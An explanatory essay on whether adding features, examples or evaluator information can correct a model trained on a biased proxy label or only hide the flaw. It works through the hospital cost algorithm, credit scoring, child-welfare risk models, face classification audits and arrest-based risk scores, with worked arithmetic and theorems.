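# Whether adding data can fix a model's objective or only hides the flaw

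## What is the difference between a model's inputs and its objective?

Hospitals in the United States use prediction software to find the sickest patients and offer them extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes one widely used program that does this by predicting what each patient will cost. Some patients cost little because they have trouble getting care, so the program ranks them too low. Suppose someone proposes to fix this by giving the program more data about each patient, such as more test results, a longer history or a home address.

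Machine learning fits a mathematical function, the model, to past cases so that it gives useful answers on new ones. Adding data sometimes works, because many of a model's failures come from a shortage of information. The hospital program has a different problem. It forecasts cost, and very ill people can cost very little. Better information about patients improves forecasts of cost, but whether it also improves forecasts of illness is a separate question. The same question arises with credit scores, checks for welfare fraud, and chatbots that learn from people's approval.

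A feature is a piece of information the model has about a case when it makes its prediction, such as a diagnosis, an age or last year's bills. A label is the answer that training attaches to each past case, which in the hospital program is the patient's bill for the following year. The objective is what training rewards. In the hospital program, that is a low loss, a number that grows as the forecast gets further from the label. For a chatbot, it is often a high reward, a score based on the judgments of an evaluator, which can be a person or a model. The true outcome is what the designer cares about, which in the hospital program is medical need.

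Often nobody has recorded the true outcome, so the designer uses a measured quantity in its place, called a proxy label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives two reasons for needing one. Some true outcomes can't be measured, such as how much crime a person really commits. Others, such as a detailed assessment of health needs, could be measured, but practical barriers prevent it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) defines label bias as a systematic difference between the proxy label and the true outcome. If the proxy for health needs is medical bills, random billing errors are not label bias, but consistently lower bills for one group of equally sick patients are.

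A label can miss the true outcome even when it looks like what the designer wanted. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a 1995 case in which the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his team trained models to help decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The label was death, and there is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths. Yet one of the models learned that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Physicians explained that this was probably because they often sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, where treatment kept them alive. The physicians wanted to know who would die if everybody got the same treatment, which no hospital record shows. Tal distinguishes this fault from label bias and argues that better labels cannot completely fix it. In the arithmetic that follows, both faults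 appear as a gap between the label and the true outcome.

### What training aims at

Y denotes the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label and X the features. If three patients have identical records but bills of 4, 6 and 11 thousand dollars, the model can't tell them apart and must give all three the same forecast. With squared error as the loss, the best forecast is the average, 7. Its squared errors are 9, 1 and 16, which total 26, while a forecast of 6 gives a total of 29. In general, the mean squared error of a forecast c equals the variance of the labels plus (c − average)², and only the second term depends on c.

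A model that minimises squared error approaches E[Y′|X], the average proxy label among cases with the same features, if it has enough data and a flexible enough form. *cc-Shapley* (2026) states this as a lemma and adds that cross-entropy, another common loss, has the same solution for yes-or-no labels, where the average is the probability of a yes. Other losses have different solutions. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) gives the example of a loss that only counts wrong answers, for which the best forecast is the most common label. All of these solutions are summaries of Y′, and the true outcome is not used to calculate them.

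It comes in only if one adds and subtracts it, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues do in the supplement to their paper:

E[Y′|X] = E[Y|X] + E[Y′ − Y|X]

The model's forecast is the average true outcome for similar cases plus the average gap between the label and the true outcome in those cases. Training fits the sum of these two averages. When bills are the label for need, a new feature can therefore lower the loss by helping to predict need or by helping to predict how far bills depart from need, and the loss doesn't distinguish between the two.

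Suppose a group of patients all have the same diagnoses, but half live near the hospital and half live far away. Each patient's need is measured as the cost, in thousands of dollars, of the care they ought to get. The distant patients are sicker, and they get only half the care they need.

| Patients | Average need, E[Y\|X] | Average gap, E[Y′ − Y\|X] | Forecast, E[Y′\|X] |
|---|---|---|---|
| All together (no address) | 10 | −3 | 7 |
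| Living near (address known) | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Living far (address known) | 12 | −6 | 6 |

Without the address, the model forecasts a cost of 7 for everyone. The address lets it separate a need of 8 from a need of 12, which is useful, but also a gap of 0 from a gap of −6. The forecasts become 8 and 6, which match average cost exactly but put the healthier patients first in the queue.

Whether adding the address helps depends on how much care the far patients miss because of distance. If they missed only 2 thousand dollars' worth, the model would forecast 9 thousand dollars for everyone without the address. With the address, it would forecast 8 thousand for the near patients and 10 thousand for the far ones. The far patients, who are sicker, would then come first, and both groups' forecasts would be closer to their need.

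A fully trained model's average forecast across all patients equals the average bill, whatever features it has. So the average shortfall on need is 3 in the first version and 1 in the second, with or without the address. A new feature can change how the shortfall is distributed among patients, for better or worse, but it cannot reduce the average.

A model with features rich enough to forecast every bill exactly would also reproduce every gap exactly. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) recommend a check called the Oracle Test, which they take from Chouldechova and colleagues. The test is to imagine a model that predicts the proxy label perfectly and consider what worries remain. These are usually about the choice of label, and adding features will not resolve them.

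With real data nobody can fill in the middle columns of the table, because Y is missing. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, got round this by creating the gap between outcome and label themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy and treated the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the true outcome. Then they built a proxy label by raising men's scores and lowering women's, by an average of up to 2.5 points each way. They left gender out of the features, but models with these features still learned the artificial bias. The features were mostly embeddings, long strings of numbers that a language model produces from a text, and a simple model could recover the applicant's gender from them almost perfectly, scoring 99.6% on a measure where guessing gets 50%.

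Isley and colleagues then tried a different set of features, consisting of 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. These criteria predicted gender only weakly (61.7% on the same measure), and models that used them showed virtually no bias when the researchers swapped the gender cues in an application. Compared with using the criteria alone, giving a model both sets of features lowered its error on the doctored scores but raised its error on the real ones. The split explains these results, because the gap between doctored and real scores affects a forecast only through E[Y′ − Y|X]. Features that barely distinguish men from women therefore turn the men's bonus and the women's penalty into nearly the same adjustment for everyone.

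The doctored bias depended only on gender, and real label bias is seldom that simple. But *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports a similar pattern in several standard datasets. Label bias damaged fairness more where the features strongly encoded a protected attribute, which is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which the law forbids certain discrimination. In two datasets where the encoding was weak, even the maximum amount of label bias made no significant difference. The choice of inputs therefore greatly affects how a flawed label causes harm, even though it doesn't change the objective.

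### Four places to add data, and one way to change the target

A home address is a feature, and most people mean adding features when they talk about giving a model more data. Data can also be added in three other places.

Adding training examples here means adding more past patients with the same kinds of record and label. A model learns from a finite set of cases, so it only approximates E[Y′|X]. More cases from the same source improve the approximation without changing E[Y′|X] itself. Records from a hospital with different billing habits change the average label for a given set of features, as do hand-picked demonstrations of good behaviour, so adding them partly changes the target.

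Data can also go to the evaluator. A chatbot has no billing record to learn from, so people or other models score its answers, and often a reward model trained to predict those scores does most of the grading. A physician who has read a patient's whole chart will score some medical advice differently from one who has read only a summary. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats every human label as a mixture of the property in question and the labeller's own cognitive, contextual and social circumstances. Telling the evaluator more changes that mixture and may bring the scores closer to the true outcome. The training objective stays the same, because the model is still rewarded for whatever the evaluator approves of.

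Finally, a developer can add instructions to the text a language model trains on, such as a note that the next examples contain deliberate mistakes. Mathematically, the instruction is another input feature. The model learns which answers earn reward when the note is present, but this training determines much less about how it will behave without the note.

Replacing the label also takes new data, but it changes the quantity that training aims at. Obermeyer and colleagues tried this on the hospital problem, training new models in the same way to predict flare-ups of chronic illness instead of total cost. Guerdan and colleagues call the choice of label "measurement" and treat it as a separate step before prediction. Past data cannot settle that choice because they lack Y, and the usual check, accuracy on cases held back from training, tests only the prediction. A designer therefore has to argue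 for a label, for example by checking whether a model trained on it also predicts other plausible measures of the same thing, or by working out how wrong the label could be before the conclusions fail.

New data can inform a model about its target or change the target. As a rough test, a model that already predicted the old label perfectly would still get a perfect score if the data only inform it. Added features, ordinary extra examples and added instructions pass this test, but a new label does not. A better-informed evaluator is harder to classify, because it changes individual scores but not the rule that produces them.

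### Corrected, hidden or moved

Added data of any of these kinds can correct a flaw, hide it or move it.

A flaw is corrected if error on the true outcome falls in every context that matters and for everyone affected. The milder version of the hospital example meets this test because adding the address cuts the error from 1 to 0 for patients who live nearby and from 3 to 2 for those who live far away. The error doesn't have to reach zero, so the flaw counts as corrected even though the estimates for distant patients are still too low. A better label might help those patients more.

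A flaw is moved if the error falls in one place and rises in another. In the table, for example, the error for near patients drops from 1 to 0, while the amount by which the model underrates far patients grows from 5 to 6. A "place" can be a group of people, a situation or a kind of outcome.

Adding data hides a flaw if it improves only the results of the tests in use. Suppose half the patients attend an expensive clinic, where the average need is 9 and the average bill is 13, and the other half attend a cheap clinic, where the average need is 11 and the average bill is 7. Without the clinic's name as an input, a model trained to predict bills forecasts 10 for everyone and misses each group's average need by 1. With the name, it forecasts 13 and 7 and misses each group's average need by 4. A hospital that scores the model on bills will see a clear improvement, because the error on each clinic's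 average bill falls from 3 to 0.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, warns that developers who evaluate a model against the same proxy label they trained it on can approve a model that predicts the wrong thing. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, say that bias from mismeasured labels is harder to detect than other kinds. Coston proposes testing whether a model predicts acceptable stand-ins for the true outcome better than it predicts something it should not, such as race. On admissions data, her test showed that the model predicted the stand-ins better than it predicted gender, but did not show the same for race. A model that passes can still predict something other than the true outcome, because the test rules out only one fault.

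To judge with any confidence whether a feature helps, somebody has to measure the true outcome for at least a few people. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a subset of cases, perhaps too small to train on, and using those cases to see which features help. Where that is impossible, they simulate the true outcome under a range of assumptions about how it relates to the features, and the answer can depend on the assumption.

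## When does more data correct a model's errors?

If the errors in a label are random, a designer can safely add a feature without ever measuring the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this as Proposition 1 in an appendix. They write the proxy label as Y′ = Y + S, where S is the label's error, and assume that S is independent of all the features, both the ones the model already has (X) and the new one (Z). Then

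E[(E[Y′|X,Z] − Y)²] ≤ E[(E[Y′|X] − Y)²]

The left side is the average squared error on the true outcome with the new feature, and the right side is the same error without it. Adding the feature can only reduce the error or leave it unchanged.

The proof splits the forecast into average need and average gap. Since S is unrelated to the features, the average gap is E[S] for every kind of patient, so a new feature Z can lower the loss only by helping to predict need. With Z, the forecast becomes E[Y|X,Z] plus E[S]. E[Y|X,Z] has the lowest squared error on Y of any forecast based on X and Z, so its error is no higher than that of E[Y|X], which ignores Z. Adding E[S] to both forecasts adds E[S]² to each error, so the comparison still holds.

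Suppose bills in the hospital example fall short of need by an average of 3 thousand dollars for both near and far patients. Without the address, the model forecasts 7 thousand dollars for everyone, which is 1 too low for the near patients and 5 too low for the far ones. With the address, it forecasts 5 and 9, which are both 3 too low. The average squared error on the two groups' needs falls from 13 to 9, and the sicker patients move to the front of the queue. The near patients' forecasts get worse, which the proposition allows because it covers the average over all patients and not each group. If the errors in the bills averaged zero, the forecasts would go from 10 for everyone to 8 and 12, and neither group's forecasts would get worse.

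The guarantee no longer holds when the label's error depends on the features, and Theorem 1 in the same paper describes cases where adding a feature then does harm. The guarantee also assumes that the model has learned the averages exactly, but a real model can fit chance patterns in its training data. Even when the average error falls, the model may still be much less accurate for one group than for another.

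### Why a model is less accurate for some groups

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), Chen, Johansson and Sontag study these differences between groups. They assume the labels are correct and split each group's error into noise, variance and bias.

Noise is the error that even the best possible forecast from the available features would make, because patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Reducing noise requires adding features that record something else about the patients. Variance is the error that comes from which patients happened to be in the training sample. A model trained on a different sample would make somewhat different forecasts, and the differences are larger when the sample is smaller. More examples reduce variance, especially if they come from a group that has few. Bias, which here has nothing to do with label bias, is the error of a model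 that is too simple for the pattern, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. Reducing bias requires a more flexible type of model.

For squared error the three terms add up, so the gap in error between groups 0 and 1 is

|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

where N, B and V are each group's average noise, bias and variance. Yes-or-no predictions need some extra weights, because a model that is usually wrong about a case benefits when chance changes its answer.

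If noise differs between two groups, a model can therefore equalise their errors only by using new information or by making worse forecasts than it could. Most methods for making models fairer accept worse forecasts, and some do so by randomising predictions. Chen and colleagues consider randomising unjustifiable for predictions such as a score of how ill a patient is. They recommend first checking whether better data could close the gap in errors.

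To find out which term matters, a designer can train the model on samples of increasing size and plot each group's error. Chen and colleagues fit these learning curves with the formula

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples. The first part shrinks as examples accumulate. The floor, δ, consists of noise and whatever bias remains however many examples the model gets.

Suppose group A's error is 0.10 + 1/√n and group B's is 0.15 + 1/√n, where n is the number of people from that group in the training set. With 10,000 people from A and 400 from B, the errors are 0.11 and 0.20. Increasing B to 10,000 people would lower its error to 0.16, removing 0.04 of the 0.09 gap. The other 0.05 is the difference between the floors, the errors that would remain with unlimited data. The designer can test whether bias contributes to that difference by trying a different type of model, since noise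 is the same for every model that uses the same features. Floors are hard to estimate in practice because the part of the error that shrinks with more data dominates at the sample sizes most people have.

Chen and colleagues tried this on census data, predicting which of 32,561 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Their model missed 44.8% of the high-earning women and 38.8% of the high-earning men. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 training examples cut the gap in this rate by 40%, and the fitted curves put it at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. But the model also wrongly labelled 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women as high earners, and the curves suggested that this gap of about 8 points would remain however many examples were added.

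The researchers also looked for groups about whom the features were least informative. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. This may be because the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case more detailed job categories might help.

Having more examples of a group did not guarantee better accuracy for it. Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients, of whom 70.8% were white and 3.4% Hispanic, and the model was most accurate for the Hispanic patients. Some of the differences between ethnic groups shrank with more examples, but the differences within particular illnesses were large. Among cancer patients, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups. In a third experiment, which predicted ratings from the text of book reviews,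 squared error was 0.358 for female authors and 0.224 for male authors. The researchers estimated that sampling more reviews for authors of the less represented gender might remove the gap.

The researchers made all of these estimates from subsets of existing data. When they shrank a dataset, the gaps widened, which is fair evidence that more examples help. The case for more features rests mainly on the mathematics, because the researchers could not add a variable that nobody had recorded.

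### Thin credit files

Credit scoring offers better evidence of the harm missing information does. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether a widely used credit score, VantageScore 3.0, predicts default equally well for all mortgage applicants. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised Americans from 2009 to 2017 with property records, lender data and a marketing dataset, and used names and addresses to infer who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority.

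Nobody can observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the mortgage. Blattner and Nelson therefore checked whether applicants had fallen at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a credit card or car loan, two years after applying. They measured accuracy as the chance that the score ranks a random person who repays above a random person who defaults. The score was 7% less accurate for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% less accurate for the poorest quarter than for the rest.

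They then tested whether the scoring method caused the gap. They trained their own models on data from 364,979 applicants, using up to 219 items from their credit reports, including separate models for each group and models that gave the groups equal weight. None of this meaningfully narrowed the gap. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the main problem was neither bias nor a shortage of minority examples.

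Differences in the files together explained much more of the accuracy gap, between 46% and 53%. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts on file and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority consumers were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Files were also less informative when they included past defaults or little variety in loan types.

The rest of the gap was mostly among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson suggest that lenders may report some groups' first defaults less reliably, or that less stable incomes make those defaults harder to predict. They also added records of payday loans, which ordinary credit reports leave out, but this did not reduce the gap. A new feature helps only if it carries information that the old ones lack, and people who struggle with payday loans often have trouble with other debts that already shows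 up in ordinary reports.

A less accurate score can lead lenders to reject good borrowers even if it isn't systematically too low. A sensible lender who knows that a score is noisy gives it less weight and relies more on the average for similar applicants. Suppose the average applicant in a group rates 50, a lender requires 60, and one applicant's file indicates a rating of 80. If the file and the group average are equally informative, the lender's estimate is 65, and the applicant gets the loan. If the noise in the file has twice the standard deviation, the file gets a quarter as much weight as the group average. The estimate drops to (0.25 × 80 + 50) / 1.25 = 56, and the lender rejects the applicant.

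Blattner and Nelson built a model of mortgage lending on this principle. To estimate how much lenders know, they compared average borrowers with those who had barely qualified for a loan. If lenders know little, the two groups default at similar rates. They identified the barely qualified borrowers from the additional loans that banks make shortly before regulators examine their lending in poorer areas. Using the model, they estimated that the standard deviation of the noise in credit scores was 2.2 times as high for minority applicants as for others.

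They then simulated a market in which scores were equally precise for both groups. Minority applicants' approval rate rose by 8 percentage points from about 35%, closing roughly half the gap with other applicants. Nearly half the gain came from lenders no longer rejecting people they would have accepted had they known the true risk. For low-income applicants, the same simulation raised approvals by only 0.8 percentage points, partly because better information also revealed applicants whom lenders should have rejected.

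The simulation assumes that lenders compete perfectly and that everyone's actual risk of default stays the same. It also assumes the extra precision without identifying a dataset that would supply it, and the failure of the payday-loan records suggests that finding one may be hard. Blattner and Nelson warn that the problem can sustain itself, because people without access to credit have few chances to build the credit files they need to get it.

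Better methods may still help with existing files. Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, found that their machine learning model was more accurate than a widely used score for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better. The model also ranked these borrowers higher than the score did. This is compatible with Blattner and Nelson's result, since a better model can improve accuracy for one group and still be more accurate for others.

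### Records that are fuller for some people

Government risk models can harm the people with the fullest files, whereas in credit, thin files harm applicants. US agencies often hold medical claims for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not for the privately insured. If a private insurer pays for a parent's mental health treatment, the agency's data may show zero treatments, as if the parent had never had any. *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness* (Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova, 2024) analyses this problem. It quotes the writer Virginia Eubanks, who argued that a tool for screening reports of child maltreatment in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, unfairly targeted poor families because it relied on data about people who use public services.

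During training, false zeros weaken the apparent link between treatment and the outcome, so the model gives treatment too little weight and shifts some of that weight to features that correlate with it. When the model is in use, they give a privately insured parent with a long history of treatment the same score as a parent with none. Akpinar and colleagues show that the group with missing records could, in theory, get too many or too few high-risk flags, but in their experiments it usually got too few. If an agency flags a fixed share of families, more of the flags then go to people with complete records.

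Researchers used birth records from a US county to test how under-reporting of private behavioural health records affects a model. Their model predicted which newborns child protective services would remove from their families within three years. They trained it once on the data as recorded and once after setting the behavioural health features to zero for mothers who were not on Medicaid. With the zeros, the model flagged Medicaid families about 10% more often. The true effect of under-reporting could be larger, since the original data probably lacked many private records. Black mothers in the county were more likely to be on Medicaid, so some of the extra flags fell on Black families. In the programme that inspired this model, a flag leads to an offer of voluntary help, but in other settings it can lead to an investigation.

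Deleting the health features entirely reversed the disparity between Medicaid families and other families rather than removing it. It also markedly increased the flagging of Black families when the model flagged less than about 7% of all families.

These results are consistent with Proposition 1. If the label is sound, even a patchy feature cannot raise the average error of a fully trained model, but the average error doesn't determine which families the model flags.

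Standard ways of handling missing data also failed. In a test on criminal records with simulated outcomes, Akpinar and colleagues set some people's prior convictions to zero, then trained a model only on rows where the number of convictions wasn't zero. The model learned the correct weights, but the disparity grew because it still had to make predictions for people with false zeros. The researchers reduced the disparity considerably, with no visible loss of accuracy, by correcting the training loss for the estimated share of missing values and replacing each zero with a best guess. To use this method, an agency must estimate how many of its zeros are false, and a separate set of private insurance claims could help it do so.

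### Faces missing from the test

Unrepresentative data can also hide a fault. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. In two existing sets of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, and in one of the sets only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. A program could misclassify a third of those women and add only about 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate on that set.

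Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set of photos of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, of whom 21.3% were darker-skinned women. The programs' error rates reached 34.7% for these women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The three vendors, IBM, Microsoft and Face++, released new versions within seven months. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested them on the same photographs and found that error had fallen by 5.72 to 8.3 percentage points overall and by 17.7 to 30.4 points for darker-skinned women. No program's error rate for darker-skinned women had started above 34.7%, so none can have ended above 17%. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group.

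The contrast with Amazon and Kairos suggests that publicity prompted the repairs. The auditors saw only the finished products, so it is less clear how much of the improvement came from new training data. *Gender Shades* is better evidence that adding data to a test helps, because its balanced photographs revealed a fault that was easy to miss with the older sets.

These figures describe products from the late 2010s and are no guide to current ones. They also concern guessing a person's gender, not recognising who someone is. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a paper about bias in image generators, cites 2019 recognition tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in which the rate of false matches differed between demographic groups by orders of magnitude.

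Some people would rather face recognition did not work well on them. Buolamwini and Gebru cite an investigation that found that US police face recognition networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that African Americans were more likely than others to be stopped and subjected to a face search. Adding darker-skinned faces to the training data could make this surveillance more effective against people who never agreed to it.

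A defender of adding the data can reply that the fault lies in how the police use the system. The data did correct the errors. Removing it would not by itself stop a single search, and it would lead to more false matches that put innocent people under suspicion. That seems right about the data. But a developer who knows who the customers are can't treat accuracy and use as entirely separate questions, because poor accuracy is one reason a police force might not buy the system. Buolamwini and Gebru call for monitoring both the accuracy of these systems and their use.

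## When does extra information make a model better at the wrong target?

Proposition 1 guarantees that extra features are safe on average when a label's errors are random, but the errors in the hospital program's label followed a pattern. Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the program's inputs, scores and label from a large academic hospital, along with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The program forecast each patient's costs from the age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed bills in the previous year's insurance claims, and did not use race.

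The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so checking its predictions only against actual costs would have revealed little wrong. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, compared with $4,995 for white patients with the same score. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059 for Black and white patients, respectively.

Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse anaemia. The hospital automatically selected people above the 97th percentile of scores for its extra-care programme. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the white patients' average of 3.8. The researchers simulated a fairer selection by swapping healthier white patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below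 it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the threshold from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The explanation is that Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but getting care also takes transport, time off work and some trust in doctors. *Disparities in Health Care Spending and Utilization*, which covers nearly 2 million people on Medicaid in three states, also reports lower spending on Black enrollees than on White enrollees, even when the same professionals or institutions treated both groups.

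A program that forecast every bill perfectly would still rank Black patients below equally sick white patients. More detailed records would make a program's forecasts more accurate without correcting that ranking.

### Changing only the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models of their own that differed only in the label. All three used the same patients, method and features, again without race. One model predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the last predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up that year. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients it rated highest in a group it had not trained on.

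| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the others, so a developer could have defended any of the three. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first row to the last. Only the label changed, so it must account for the increase. The share in the last row may still be too low, because a patient counts as having a condition only if somebody has diagnosed it.

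The program's manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own records of 3,695,943 patients. Black patients there had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, without adding features or changing the sample or training process. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%, although the test somewhat favours the new label because health is part of both the index and the measure of success.

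Giving doctors more information did much less. For patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital sent primary care doctors extra details from the patient's records and asked them to consider enrolment. The group that eventually enrolled was 19.2% Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health in each band would have produced 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the doctors' judgment isn't the only explanation, but the extra information clearly did not undo the effect of the label.

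### A condition for leaving a feature out

A designer who is stuck with a bad label can still choose which features to give the model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when adding one does harm. As before, Y is the true outcome, Y′ the proxy label, X the existing features and Z the new one. Write Ŷ₁ for the forecast without the new feature, E[Y′|X], and Ŷ₂ for the forecast with it, E[Y′|X,Z]. Theorem 1 states that

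E[(Ŷ₂ − Y)²] − E[(Ŷ₁ − Y)²] = V − 2C

where

V = E[Var(Y′|X)] − E[Var(Y′|X,Z)]

C = E[Cov(Ŷ₂, Y|X)]

The left side is the change in squared error on the true outcome, so a positive number means the feature has made the model worse. V is the amount by which the feature reduces error on the proxy label, which is never negative. A developer would normally count V as a benefit, but here it counts against the feature because it also measures how far the new forecasts spread apart among people who used to get the same one. That spread adds error unless the forecasts move with the true outcome, and C measures how much they do. The feature helps only if C is more than half of V.

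The proof starts by expanding the expected squared error of any forecast Ŷ into E[Ŷ²] − 2E[ŶY] + E[Y²]. The last term is the same for both models, so it cancels when their errors are compared. Among people with the same X, the new forecasts average to the old one, so E[Ŷ²] grows by exactly the extra spread, V, and E[ŶY] grows by C.

We can check this with the home address from the first hospital example. Adding it split a forecast of 7 thousand dollars into 8 for the near patients and 6 for the far ones, so V is 1. But their needs were 8 and 12, so the address lowered the forecast for the group with the greater need, and C is −2. The error should rise by 1 + 4 = 5, and it does, from 13 to 18. In the milder version, where the far patients missed only 2 thousand dollars of care, C is +2 and the error falls from 5 to 2.

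A feature can also do harm by moving forecasts too far in the right direction. Suppose patients at one clinic need $9,500 of care and are billed $7,000, while patients at another need $10,500 and are billed $13,000. A forecast of $10,000 for everyone is off from their true need by $500. Adding the clinic's name changes the forecasts to $7,000 and $13,000, which are both off by $2,500. This would hurt a hospital that used the forecasts to set budgets, but it would help one that only wanted to rank patients, because the needier patients now have the higher forecast.

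Corollary 1 gives a simpler test for a single feature Z that enters the forecast linearly, as f(X) + cZ. Leaving Z out lowers the error on the true outcome if, among people who are alike in every other feature, Z correlates with the proxy label but has either the opposite correlation or no correlation with the true outcome. This follows from the theorem because c has the same sign as Z's correlation with the label, and C equals c times the covariance of Z and Y. If the two correlations have opposite signs, C is negative, so V − 2C must be positive.

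Anyone with the training data can calculate the correlation with the label, but calculating the correlation with the true outcome, Y, requires either some measurements of Y or an assumption about it.

### Arrests and neighbourhoods

In the United States, judges often consult a risk score when they decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. They want to know whether the person will commit crimes, but developers train the scores on records of later arrests and convictions. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this situation. Z is the level of police enforcement in a person's neighbourhood. B₀ and B₁ are the person's past and future criminal behaviour, and A₀ and A₁ are past and future arrests:

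A₀ = αZ + γB₀ + noise

A₁ = αZ + γB₁ + noise

Here α is the effect of policing on arrests and γ is the effect of behaviour on arrests. The model's other two parameters are β, the effect of neighbourhood on behaviour, and δ, which links past behaviour to future behaviour. Every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so predicting the average for everyone gives a mean squared error of 1.

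Suppose α, γ and δ are all 0.4 and β is 0, which means that people behave the same way wherever they live. The formulas that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues supply then give these results:

| Model | Prediction | Error on future arrests | Error on future behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for everyone | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Trained on arrests, without neighbourhood | 0.224A₀ | 0.950 | 0.978 |
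| Trained on arrests, with neighbourhood | 0.076A₀ + 0.370Z | 0.835 | 1.140 |
| Trained on behaviour, with neighbourhood | 0.190A₀ − 0.076Z | 1.006 | 0.970 |

Adding the neighbourhood to a model trained on arrests greatly improves its forecasts of arrests, but the model then predicts behaviour less accurately than it would by giving everyone the same score.

The problem arises because the record of past arrests is a collider, meaning a variable with two causes. More crime and more policing both lead to more arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the more heavily policed area probably committed fewer crimes, because police there catch people more often for the same behaviour. That person will also tend to commit fewer crimes in future, but is more likely to be arrested again because the area is still heavily policed. Among people with equal records, neighbourhood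 therefore has a positive covariance with future arrests (0.310) and a negative covariance with future behaviour (−0.064), which is the problem of opposite signs described in Corollary 1.

The model with both features predicts 0.446 for someone with a past arrest record of 1 and a neighbourhood policing level of 1, and −0.293 for someone with the same record and a policing level of −1. Their expected future behaviour is 0.114 and 0.267 respectively, so the model ranks them in the wrong order.

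The last row of the table shows that the neighbourhood is useful information. A model trained on behaviour would give it a small negative weight to correct for heavier policing, and would predict behaviour better than any other model in the table. A developer who tested that model against arrests would reject it, because its error of 1.006 is higher than the error from always predicting the average.

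How much this matters in practice depends on β, and police departments often send more officers to places with more crime. With the other numbers unchanged, the opposite signs disappear once β exceeds about 0.085. Including the neighbourhood still does harm until β reaches about 0.38, because the model trained on arrests gives it too much weight, but helps above that value.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. One model used age and past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Because nobody knew who had really reoffended, they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The model without the district did better if people arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and record, while the model with it did better if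 they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Arrest records can't settle which assumption is right. The exercise therefore shows that a developer needs to find out how reoffending differs between districts, but it does not prove that real risk scores should leave out location.

### Two tests against measured health

Health data allow a better test because researchers can measure something closer to the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital's data, released by Obermeyer's team to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost. One used all 150 predictors, and the other used the 128 that described the patient's current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected had at least three chronic diseases the next year.

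The smaller model found more of these high-needs patients however many places the programme had, and it also selected more Black patients. Past costs predict future costs well, partly because they reveal who tends to get care. But the experiment removed all 22 predictors at once, so it doesn't show whether past costs or the demographic details made the larger model do worse.

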